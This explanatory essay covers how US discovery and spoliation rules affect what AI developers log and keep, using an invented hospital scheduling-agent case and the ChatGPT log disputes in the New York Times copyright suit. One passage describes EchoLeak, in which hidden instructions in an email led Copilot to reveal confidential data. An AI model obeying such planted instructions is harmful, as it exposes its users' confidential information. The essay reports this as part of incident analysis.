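# How Evidence Rules in Litigation Affect What AI Developers Record

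## What AI developers record and how a lawsuit reaches it

Evidence rules govern what information the two sides in a lawsuit must exchange, what a judge or jury may see, and what happens when something relevant has gone missing. They matter to companies that build AI systems because these companies hold most of the information about how their systems behaved. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, list user interaction logs, safety incident reports and internal evaluation metrics among the data that only the companies have. In the stage of a US lawsuit called discovery, each side must hand over relevant records on request. A person who sues a developer over harm from an AI system can therefore demand the relevant files, but the developer will already have chosen what to record in them.

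Developers know that a court may order them to hand over their files, and this may change what they write down. People disagree about whether it leads them to record more or less. The answer affects more than compensation, because regulators, outside researchers and the developers' own engineers need the same logs and reports to find out why a system failed.

### An invented case

A hospital books and rearranges appointments with an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. One week the agent starts canceling urgent appointments to make room in a full calendar. A heart patient loses a cardiology visit and has a heart attack nine days later. The patient sues the developer, which built the agent and runs it for the hospital.

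The developer keeps activity logs for 30 days and monitoring flags for two years. It has results from a pre-release test in which the same fault appeared in 2% of runs. An engineer began an incident report after the hospital complained, but it is still a draft. Staff also discussed the problem in a chat app that automatically deletes messages.

### Five kinds of record

Software writes the activity log automatically, without anyone choosing which conversations to record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines the log as a record of all of an agent's inputs and outputs: the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written-out reasoning, the actions it planned and those it took. A full log also covers the code around the model, which passes requests to tools and returns their results, along with timestamps, session identifiers and the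 model version. Developers use logs to run the service, fix faults and look for misuse. In the hospital case, the log is the record most likely to show whether the agent overlooked the word "urgent" or got a wrong answer from the calendar. It may not settle the matter, because the written-out reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

A monitoring flag also begins automatically. To help the developer enforce its usage policy, a classifier, which is a program that sorts content by risk, scores a conversation or action and flags it if it looks dangerous. Employees sometimes review the flag afterwards. Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy, for example, allows authorized employees to read flagged content and confirm or correct the classification. An employee's confirmation is much more useful than a score alone to a plaintiff who wants to show that the company knew of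 a problem. But there may be no flag at all, because most monitoring looks for misuse by people, and a scheduling mistake doesn't violate a usage policy. Some newer monitoring is broader. Anthropic's latest system can also help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Test results exist because an engineer, a safety researcher or an outside evaluator chose a situation to test, and software recorded each run. The hospital developer has its 2% figure only because somebody thought to simulate a full calendar. Developers use test results to help decide whether a model is ready for release and whether a new version is better than the old one.

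An incident report takes more deliberate effort, because someone has to write down after a failure what went wrong, why, and what should change. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the report name the exact model version, settings and tools involved and include the activity log with sensitive parts blacked out. They also recommend that the developer keep the full log available for investigators. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had identified them and complied anyway.

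Internal messages are the emails and chats that employees write at work. Employees decide what to put in writing, while the company chooses the app and how long to keep the messages. Messages are untidy, but they are often the only record of what people thought of a test result at the time, such as whether anyone considered 2% a reason to delay the release.

### Four decisions about each record

"Keeping records" involves four decisions: whether to create a record, how much detail to include, how long to keep it, and with whom to share it. A developer can make each decision separately. For example, Anthropic's new monitoring system creates a "Safety Case" whenever it detects a potential threat, but according to Pogorelec, the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses.

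Ezell and colleagues want developers to record a lot of detail by default, keep it for a limited period at first, and extend that period when an investigation requires it. They want longer periods where agents do riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions. An agent that can cancel a cardiology appointment seems to qualify for longer retention. Strauss and colleagues argue for giving outside researchers access to data from deployed systems. They accept that disclosure may expose companies to liability, and think companies that share data probably need legal protection.

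A lawsuit affects some of the four decisions more than others. Once a suit is pending or reasonably expected, the developer has a duty to preserve relevant records and must suspend its usual deletion schedule for them. Discovery then largely removes its choice about whether to share them. But a party only has to hand over existing documents, not write new ones, though the other side's lawyers can question its staff under oath about what they remember. The developer therefore still chooses what to record and in how much detail, except where a law requires particular logs.

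### How long developers keep records

The large developers publish how long they keep what customers type and what the models answer. These policies do not cover test results, incident reports or staff chats. Anthropic's retention periods are in *How long do you store my organization's data?* and, for consumers, in *How long do you store my data?*. The periods for OpenAI and Google are in OpenAI's developer documentation, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the *Abuse monitoring* policy and Google's cloud platform documentation. In the table, "API" means the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

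| Service | Ordinary prompts and responses | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, consumer Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Longer if security requires it |
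| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google, most of its own models on Google Cloud | No abuse-monitoring log unless a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |

Anthropic keeps data attached to user feedback longer, for five years, so a bug report from the hospital could have preserved the relevant exchange. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also keep data longer when the law requires it, as OpenAI had to do with ChatGPT logs during The New York Times' copyright suit.

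These periods are short compared with the two or three years that most US states give an injured person to sue. A developer with a 30-day rule will usually have deleted the log of a canceled appointment before the patient has found a lawyer, unless someone warns it early. The two-year flags will often still exist, so the developer can be left with a flag showing that something looked wrong but no record of what it was.

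OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes zero data retention as an arrangement for approved business customers in which the company does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic and OpenAI still keep some records other than this content under such agreements. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI keeps audit logs of administrative events such as changes to users and access keys.

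In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering the arrangement for its most capable models and required 30 days' retention instead. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. The company expected customers to dislike the rule, and wrote in a risk report that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). That August, OpenAI instead previewed a system in which automated monitoring looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity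 of an alert.

Anthropic then took a similar step, announcing on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that business customers would be able to hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. A public beta opened in November. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default retention period for the most capable models is still thirty days, but eligible customers have a zero-retention option until they move to the new system.

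Under these designs, the customer has the logs. If the hospital had used one of them, it would have the record of what the agent did, and the developer would have little more than an alert. A patient who sued only the developer would have to get the log from the hospital, and it would exist only if the hospital had chosen to keep it long enough. Neither company gives lawsuits as a reason. Anthropic wanted to catch attacks, and the customers wanted confidentiality, often because their own regulators demand it. Liability is at most one of several pressures on retention, and the others are much easier to see in this episode.

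### From complaint to trial or settlement

State law mostly governs negligence and product liability in the United States. Federal courts hear many such cases when the parties come from different states, and they apply the state's liability law and the federal rules of procedure.

The patient's lawyers open the suit with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. When they write it, they know about the canceled appointment and the heart attack but have not seen the 2% test. The developer can answer the complaint or ask the judge to dismiss it. In deciding whether to dismiss, a federal judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim.

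If the case survives, the parties usually spend months or years on discovery. They exchange documents, send each other written questions and question witnesses under oath. This is normally when the patient first sees the developer's tests, reports and chats. Afterwards either side can ask for summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. At trial a jury, or sometimes a judge alone, decides whether the patient has proved that the claim is more likely true than not.

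Few civil suits reach trial. The parties can settle at any point, and both sides estimate how a jury would respond to the documents they have seen. A damaging test result can therefore cost the developer a lot of money even if no juror reads it. England has a stage comparable to discovery, called disclosure, while most EU countries give litigants no general right to search an opponent's files.

### What the patient must prove

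A negligence claim has four elements:

1. The developer owed the patient a duty of care.
2. It breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
3. The breach caused the harm. The harm would not have happened without it, and harm of that general kind was foreseeable.
4. The patient suffered actual damage, such as a physical injury.

Test results and messages bear mostly on breach. Courts sometimes reason about breach with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose that the test runs resembled real use, that one wrongful cancellation in a thousand leads to a serious injury, and that such an injury costs $1 million. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $20 per run.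 At 10,000 runs a month, that is $200,000, and a rule that a nurse must approve every urgent cancellation would probably cost far less. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it shows how the test's 2% figure helps the patient's lawyers, who would otherwise have to estimate P without internal data.

The activity log matters more for causation. The developer may argue that a hospital clerk canceled the appointment or told the agent to clear the calendar, and if the log has been deleted, neither side can use it to prove its account.

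In product liability, the patient must show that the developer is in the business of supplying a product, that the product was defective when it left the developer's control, and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because one copy departs from the intended design, the design itself is unsafe, or the warnings are inadequate. Liability for a faulty copy is strict, so it applies however careful the maker was. Claims about design and warnings are closer to negligence. For a design claim, many states require proof of a reasonable alternative design, while others judge the design by whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An agent that asks a person before it cancels anything urgent would be an obvious alternative. The "left the developer's control" requirement is hard to apply to software that the developer runs on its own servers and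 keeps updating, so the patient may need the version number in the log to show which design was in use that week.

US courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims proceed over the suicide of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. The court allowed the claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly includes software as a product.

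Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence should be the main basis for claims against developers, because it is flexible enough for models that do many different jobs. The article also proposes adding a rule to negligence law that would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. Under this rule, the heart patient might reach a jury with only the canceled appointment as evidence of breach. It would then be the developer that needed good records, to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

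## Which records an opponent can demand in discovery

The heart patient's lawyers have to ask for records they can only guess exist, such as the 2% test and the draft incident report. In US federal court, two Federal Rules of Civil Procedure largely determine what they get. Rule 34 sets out how one side requests documents and data from the other, and Rule 26(b)(1) limits what it can request.

### How a request works

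The patient's lawyers send the developer a list of the items or categories they want, described "with reasonable particularity". A request for "all tests of how the agent handles a full calendar" would qualify, but "everything about safety" probably would not. The developer normally has 30 days to answer. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and say whether it is withholding anything. If the two sides can't agree, the patient can ask the court to order production. A magistrate judge, who handles much of the pretrial work for a federal district judge, often decides.

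Rule 34 covers data in any medium, including drafts, chats and databases. A party can hand over copies or let the other side inspect the data. OpenAI chose inspection for its training data in the copyright suit brought against it by The New York Times and other publishers. The publishers' lawyers and experts had to travel to a single room in San Francisco to search the data, according to the publishers' court filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

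Rule 34 generally lets an opponent demand only records that already exist. When OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, for example, they could not use the rule to make OpenAI write any. They could only send written questions or depose a witness whom the company had to choose and prepare. The boundary is less clear for databases. Extracting selected rows creates a new file, but courts usually treat this as producing existing data.

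### Relevance and proportionality

Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party can obtain any nonprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. (Privileged information includes confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice.) Relevance is easy to show, because the information has to bear on a fact that matters to the case but doesn't have to be admissible at trial. A developer that plans to defend itself by telling the jury how carefully it tests its agents makes its testing program relevant.

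The same limits apply to the party that sued. The patient will have to produce medical records. OpenAI has asked for the prompts behind an exhibit in which the Times showed ChatGPT copying its articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

Proportionality is where most of the argument happens. The rule lists six factors:

1. The importance of the issues at stake. Patient safety is a stronger reason for discovery than an unpaid invoice.
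2. The amount in controversy. A serious heart attack may justify a search that a missed dental cleaning would not.
3. The parties' relative access to the information. The developer has nearly all of it, which favors the patient.
4. The parties' resources. A large AI company can afford more than a startup.
5. The importance of the discovery in resolving the issues.
6. Whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

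No formula combines the factors, so two judges could reasonably reach different results on the same request. Rule 26(b)(2)(B) separately covers electronic data that is hard to retrieve, such as old backups. The party that holds the data must show that retrieving it would cause undue burden or cost. Even then, the judge can order production for good cause and can make the requesting party pay for it.

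### Records that someone else holds

Rule 34 applies to records in a party's "possession, custody, or control". A party can control files on another company's servers. Many courts ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain them, and federal courts in New York also consider whether it can obtain them in practice. A developer that rents storage from a cloud provider therefore still controls the logs it keeps there.

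Logs that belong to customers are harder to obtain. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI says it does not have possession, custody or control of the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise version. The newer monitoring designs, in which the customer holds the content, would strengthen that position. The patient would then have to subpoena the hospital under Rule 45, which covers people and organizations outside the lawsuit, or sue the hospital as well. A contract that let the developer fetch the logs whenever it investigated a fault might still give it control.

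### Protective orders and de-identification

Confidentiality is rarely enough to justify refusing a request, but a developer can ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c), which sets conditions on how the other side handles the material. A typical order lets only the lawyers and their experts see the most sensitive files, forbids any use outside the case, and requires the recipients to return or destroy everything at the end. The order deters misuse of a conversation through the threat of penalties, while de-identification limits what the recipients can learn from it by removing names, addresses and other details that point to a particular person.

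People tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families, and a combination of such details can identify someone even after names are removed from chat logs produced in discovery. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) criticized a court for relying on anonymization when nobody had notified the users or asked for their consent.

A judge may unseal a company's own documents, even those under a protective order, once a party relies on them in a motion. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, reports that unsealed records in that case include a message from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, about an "existential threat" to publishers from AI products that are "largely substitutive".

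### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train their models and that ChatGPT reproduced some of those articles for users. OpenAI relies on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without a license. Courts have since combined the case with suits by other publishers and by authors. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which contain users' prompts and the model's answers, to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

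OpenAI had tens of billions of these logs. In July 2025 the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to produce a sample of 120 million. OpenAI objected that each additional record would add engineering and computing costs, and offered 20 million, which it would de-identify first. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. The random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. It left out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

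Twenty million is a lot for a sample, but the publishers were looking for something rare. Cochran's formula, which a California court had used in a similar suit by music publishers against Anthropic, gives the number of records *n* needed to estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *e*:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 reproduces an article, and that the publishers want to estimate this rate to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence. Then z is 1.96, p is 0.0001, e is 0.00001, and the required sample size n is about 3.8 million conversations.

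In October 2025 OpenAI changed its offer, proposing to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that at least 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant conversations. The publishers would have to trust OpenAI's search to find those conversations. The publishers asked the court to order production of the whole sample.

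Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted the request on November 7, mainly because OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and its own "exhaustive de-identification" would fail to protect users. OpenAI had cited the California court's sampling method with approval, but Wang's *Order* pointed out that the court later ordered Anthropic to produce its entire sample of 5 million records.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. The News Plaintiffs (2025) opposed the request in a letter that called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext". Wang refused, explaining that logs without any copied articles might still bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, so a search for copied text would miss relevant material. For instance, if OpenAI argued that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to news, a random sample of ordinary chats would help test that argument. The law-firm blog Data Privacy and Security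 Insider lists three safeguards that satisfied Wang on privacy: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order.

OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein. In its memorandum, OpenAI (2025) also challenged another order to give the same 20 million logs to the authors. Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeals court decision about the privacy of wiretapped phone calls. Stein found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest, because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He also wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Wang did not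 have to explain why she had rejected the search proposal, because she had adequately explained why she ordered the full sample.

The affirmance has limited weight as precedent because a district judge overturns this kind of order only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law. Another magistrate judge could still accept a developer's offer to search its own logs, since Stein did not decide that every court must reject one.

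De-identification also involved a good deal of discretion. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, according to the News Plaintiffs. At a hearing the next month, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week later. The publishers could search it but, by OpenAI's account, could not copy or print anything not directly relevant to the case.

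### The 88 million logs and the president's journal

In January 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang largely rejected a series of the publishers' requests to expand discovery, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. But on March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and parts of the personal journal of its president, Greg Brockman.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They were therefore more likely than later logs to contain copied text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and "recently discovered".

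The News Plaintiffs describe two internal datasets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, which together match the number in the order. OpenAI had already de-identified them for its own work on whether its models reproduced copyrighted text. It objected that they were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same pool as the 20 million sample. That is a reasonable proportionality argument, since a second batch of similar evidence adds less than the first. But OpenAI had little basis for objecting to the cost of de-identification, because it had already done that work.

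OpenAI had also opposed the demand for the journal. Wang's order was short and left the reasons to a later opinion, so it shows little about how she weighed the journal's privacy against its relevance. It does show that an executive cannot count on keeping work-related thoughts out of a lawsuit by writing them in a journal instead of an email. The order covered only portions of the journal, which fits the usual practice of separating relevant entries from the rest.

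Discovery disputes continued after March. Wang found the first deposition of OpenAI's witness on its logs inadequate and ordered a second, which took place in April. She denied, for the time being, a request for OpenAI's later internal evaluations of copied text. In July the publishers asked for sanctions over deleted logs and over OpenAI's statements to the court about its ability to search them. In early November the case had still not reached trial, and the parties were waiting for a decision on summary judgment (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

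### The hospital case, record by record

The patient's own entry in the activity log, if it still exists after the 30-day limit, is the easiest record to justify demanding. It bears directly on causation, and copying one session costs almost nothing.

Other patients' sessions would show how often the agent canceled urgent visits, but they also contain those patients' medical details. A judge could follow the ChatGPT orders and require a de-identified sample under a protective order. The sample could be much smaller than OpenAI's because the fault is more common. By Cochran's formula, about 3,000 sessions would be enough to estimate a failure rate near 2% to within half a percentage point.

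The developer has already sorted its monitoring flags by type, so it would struggle to argue that producing them is burdensome. The patient could expect to get the flags on this hospital's agent and any reviewer's notes. Flags on unrelated products, such as a chatbot someone used for fraud, would be irrelevant.

The 2% test is relevant to claims of both carelessness and defective design. The developer might object that its test methods are trade secrets, but a judge would normally issue a protective order rather than excuse the developer from handing over the test. The main dispute would probably be over related tests. A judge might allow the patient to see scheduling tests on earlier versions of the agent but refuse a request for every test the company has ever run.

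Rule 34 allows a party to "test, or sample" what the other side holds, so the patient's expert could ask for supervised access to the version in use that week and simulate a full calendar. That depends on whether the developer still has that version, including the code and settings around the model. The patient cannot use the rule to make the developer run a new test.

The incident report is discoverable even though it is a draft, unless privilege or a related protection applies. The developer doesn't have to finish it before handing it over. If the engineer stopped before the paragraph on causes, the patient's lawyers will get the report without it and will have to question the engineer under oath about the causes.

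The two sides would usually negotiate which employees' chats to search and which search terms to use. The search won't find messages the app has already deleted, but copies may survive on someone's phone or in a screenshot. The patient can ask for those too if the developer controls them.

### Does a large archive protect a developer?

Holding billions of logs gives a developer some protection against discovery requests. OpenAI's objections about cost helped reduce the demand from 120 million logs to 20 million, which was at most one in a thousand of the logs it held. But OpenAI still had to produce logs, because a court can easily make a huge archive manageable by sampling it.

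The argument that producing records is too burdensome also depends on the archive being hard to search. OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of output logs for specific content and would have to build one. The publishers now say that it already had such tools. OpenAI answered that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

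Whichever side is right, the dispute suggests that discovery can discourage developers from preparing logs for safety work and research. Safety teams need searchable logs, and researchers need logs without personal details. Preparing logs in either way makes them cheaper to produce in a lawsuit, which weakens the developer's objection to producing them. It also makes it easier for the next opponent to request them, as the authors suing OpenAI did after it had prepared its sample for the publishers. A company that cared only about limiting discovery would have a reason to leave its archive disorganized or, better still, to keep a small one, since it can't produce records that it routinely deleted before anyone expected a lawsuit.

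The ChatGPT dispute is an extreme case, though, because it involves a very rich defendant, copyright claims over millions of works, and a defense that makes ordinary conversations relevant. An injured patient suing a small developer would find it much harder to get millions of logs, and would rarely need them.

### Narrower disclosure in continental Europe

Courts in continental Europe usually expect a party to name the document it wants. German judges can order production of a document that one of the parties has referred to, but they do not normally allow a general search for useful evidence. French judges can also order production of particular documents, in some circumstances before a suit begins.

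A heart patient in Munich could probably identify the log of the canceled appointment, because an agent that changes a calendar presumably leaves a record. The patient would find it much harder to ask for the 2% test without knowing that anyone had run one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives people injured by defective products a better chance of obtaining such evidence.

European plaintiffs may be able to get a US developer's files in the meantime. A federal statute, section 1782 of Title 28, lets a US court order a person or company in its district to produce documents for use in a foreign lawsuit. The patient in Munich could ask a judge in California for the test results, though the judge could refuse.

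## Penalties for deleting or losing records

A company can usually delete its old logs, chats and test results unless a law requires it to keep them or it has a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit. Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. It can be accidental or deliberate, and judges penalize the two very differently.

### When the duty to preserve begins

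In US federal courts, the duty to preserve records begins when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably expected. Judges developed this test case by case, and no rule of procedure fixes the date. A filed complaint or a lawyer's letter threatening to sue starts the duty, and a report that the product has seriously injured someone may start it too. A developer doesn't have the duty merely because it knows that AI agents make mistakes and that somebody may sue one day. Otherwise, every company would have to keep all its records forever.

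The company must then issue a legal hold, an internal instruction to suspend routine deletion of anything relevant. The best-known description of a hold comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision by a federal court in New York. The court also made clear that a company need not keep every email and electronic document it has.

To carry out a litigation hold, AI developers have to do more than email their staff, because software deletes most of their logs on a schedule. An engineer has to change that schedule for the right customers, dates and model versions. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. Without these controls, a developer may have to choose between keeping everything and losing records the hold covers.

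### Six questions under Rule 37(e)

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs the loss of electronic records, which include nearly everything an AI developer keeps. Its current version took effect on December 1, 2015. A judge who applies it has to work through up to six questions:

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the record when it disappeared? If not, the inquiry ends.
2. Is the record really lost? If a log is gone from one server but a copy survives on another, nobody has lost it.
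3. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to preserve it? The standard is not perfection. Judges consider a party's resources and its experience of litigation, so they expect more of a large AI company than of a small clinic.
4. Can the parties restore or replace the record through more discovery, for example from a backup or from someone else's files? If so, Rule 37(e) provides no penalty.
5. Did the loss prejudice the other side, meaning that it hurt that side's ability to make its case?
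6. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the record's use in the lawsuit?

If a party didn't intend the loss but it prejudiced the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These can still be serious. The judge can let the jury hear about the deletion, bar the party from making a particular argument, or even treat a disputed fact as established.

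If the judge finds intent, four harsher penalties become available. The judge can presume that the missing record was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume the same (an adverse-inference instruction), dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment, which means the party loses without a trial. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, points out that a judge who finds intent doesn't have to find prejudice separately.

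Prejudice is hard to prove because nobody can read the missing record. The rule lets judges decide who has to prove it. They are more likely to find prejudice when the record was central to the dispute, as the activity log would be in the hospital case.

Rule 37(e) does not cover physical evidence. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit because the plaintiff had failed to preserve the crashed car and General Motors could no longer test it. The court did not require proof of bad faith. Courts would apply this older case law to an engineer's handwritten notebook, but Rule 37(e) to the same notes in a shared document.

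### Why careless deletion rarely leads to an adverse inference

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether negligence was enough to justify an adverse inference against a party that had lost evidence. Those covering New York, California and several other states held that it was, while others required bad faith.

The committee that wrote the new rule chose the stricter test for two reasons. An adverse inference depends on the idea that people destroy evidence because it would hurt them. That makes sense for someone who deletes a log on purpose, but a log lost because an engineer forgot to change a setting could have helped either side. The committee also heard that companies were spending large sums to keep far more data than they needed because they feared severe penalties for a mistake. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the chair of the drafting subcommittee hoped the rule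 would "promote reasonable steps", cure prejudice and deter intentional failures.

Direct proof of intent is rare, so judges often infer it from circumstances, such as the timing of a deletion, the loss of only damaging records, or a departure from the company's own policy. If a developer normally keeps monitoring flags for two years but deletes one after two months, just after a patient's lawyer has written, a judge has good reason to suspect intent. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court for New York held that a party only has to show that intent was more likely than not, and confirmed that even gross negligence isn't enough.

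The rule distinguishes measures that cure prejudice from penalties for intent, but the two are harder to separate in practice. Jurors who hear that a company deleted a log after getting a lawyer's letter may conclude, without any instruction from the judge, that the log would have hurt the company's case. The committee warned judges not to let the milder measures have the effect of the harsher ones, but judges have little control over what jurors conclude.

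State courts apply their own rules, and some still allow an adverse inference when a party loses records through negligence. England requires people who know they may become parties to a suit to take reasonable steps to preserve documents. English judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, and they can draw inferences from the loss of a document. In Germany, if a party destroys a document to keep an opponent from using it, the court may accept the opponent's account of its contents. German courts have also eased the opponent's burden of proof in some cases of careless loss.

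### Google's self-deleting chats

The best-known recent cases concern Google's internal chat system. Messages disappeared after 24 hours if chat history was off, which was the default for one-to-one conversations. The video game company Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over its control of the Android app store. Google put more than 350 employees under a legal hold and automatically kept their emails, but it left each employee to decide which chats were relevant and turn on history for them.

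In March 2023, Judge James Donato of the federal court in San Francisco found that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve employees' chats and had intended to keep them out of the lawsuit. Google could have turned on chat history for everyone under the litigation hold. It didn't check whether employees were saving relevant chats. It had also assured the court that it was preserving evidence, but hadn't mentioned how it handled chats.

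Judge Donato inferred intent from a system that Google understood, could have changed and left running, so Epic didn't need a memo ordering the destruction of evidence. But he refused to rule for Epic because of the missing chats alone. He ordered Google to pay legal fees, and he later instructed the jury that it could infer the deleted chats would have been unfavorable to Google. In December 2023 the jury found for Epic. Nobody can say how much the instruction affected the verdict, since jurors don't give reasons and Epic had plenty of other evidence.

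The US government complained about the same chats in two antitrust cases against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He declined to impose sanctions because they would not have changed his decision, but he warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so "at its own peril". In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over online advertising technology. She wrote that Google's handling of evidence might well deserve sanctions, but saw no need for an adverse inference because the surviving evidence already proved the government's case.

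The consequences differed mainly because Epic's case had a jury. Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves, and a judge who already agrees with the party requesting an adverse inference doesn't need to draw one. Neither judge approved of the deletions. If the surviving evidence had been weaker, they would have had to decide whether the missing chats should change the outcome.

The developer in the hospital case also uses a chat app that deletes messages automatically, and the patient would probably ask for a jury. After Donato's ruling, the developer should turn off automatic deletion centrally for everyone involved with the scheduling agent, rather than tell employees to save whatever seems important.

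### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The publishers suing OpenAI also accuse it of losing ChatGPT's output logs. On January 23, 2024, less than a month after it sued, The New York Times reminded OpenAI in writing to preserve the models' output. OpenAI continued to delete "temporary" chats and conversations that users had chosen to delete. A year later, the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order OpenAI to keep these conversations. At first she refused to order OpenAI to keep them all and told the two sides to discuss privacy and technology.

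They did not agree. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting output logs until further notice and to store separately any that were due for deletion. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws would require it to erase. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and Maatman and colleagues explain that she refused within days because she thought it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

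OpenAI (2025) argued in a brief on May 23 that users own their conversations and write about household budgets, wedding vows and confidential business plans because they can delete those conversations. It also argued that it would have to build and maintain new infrastructure to keep everything, when by the publishers' own estimate at most 0.006% of the data was relevant. It compared the order to making Google stop every Gmail user from deleting email in case someone had sent a copied article. The Decoder reported a further objection, that storing deleted chats for longer would increase the risk of a data breach.

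Even at the 0.006% rate, ten billion logs would contain 600,000 relevant conversations. OpenAI's better argument was that the many billions of logs it already kept would contain plenty of examples. The publishers replied that the deleted chats might be different, because someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete the evidence.

OpenAI called this speculation and offered to test it with two anonymized random samples, one of the chats it normally kept and one that also included chats due for deletion. The publishers rejected the offer. The comparison would have been a sensible way to find out whether the chats due for deletion were unusual, but it couldn't have recovered anything OpenAI had already deleted.

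District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place that June. On October 9, 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts the parties had listed.

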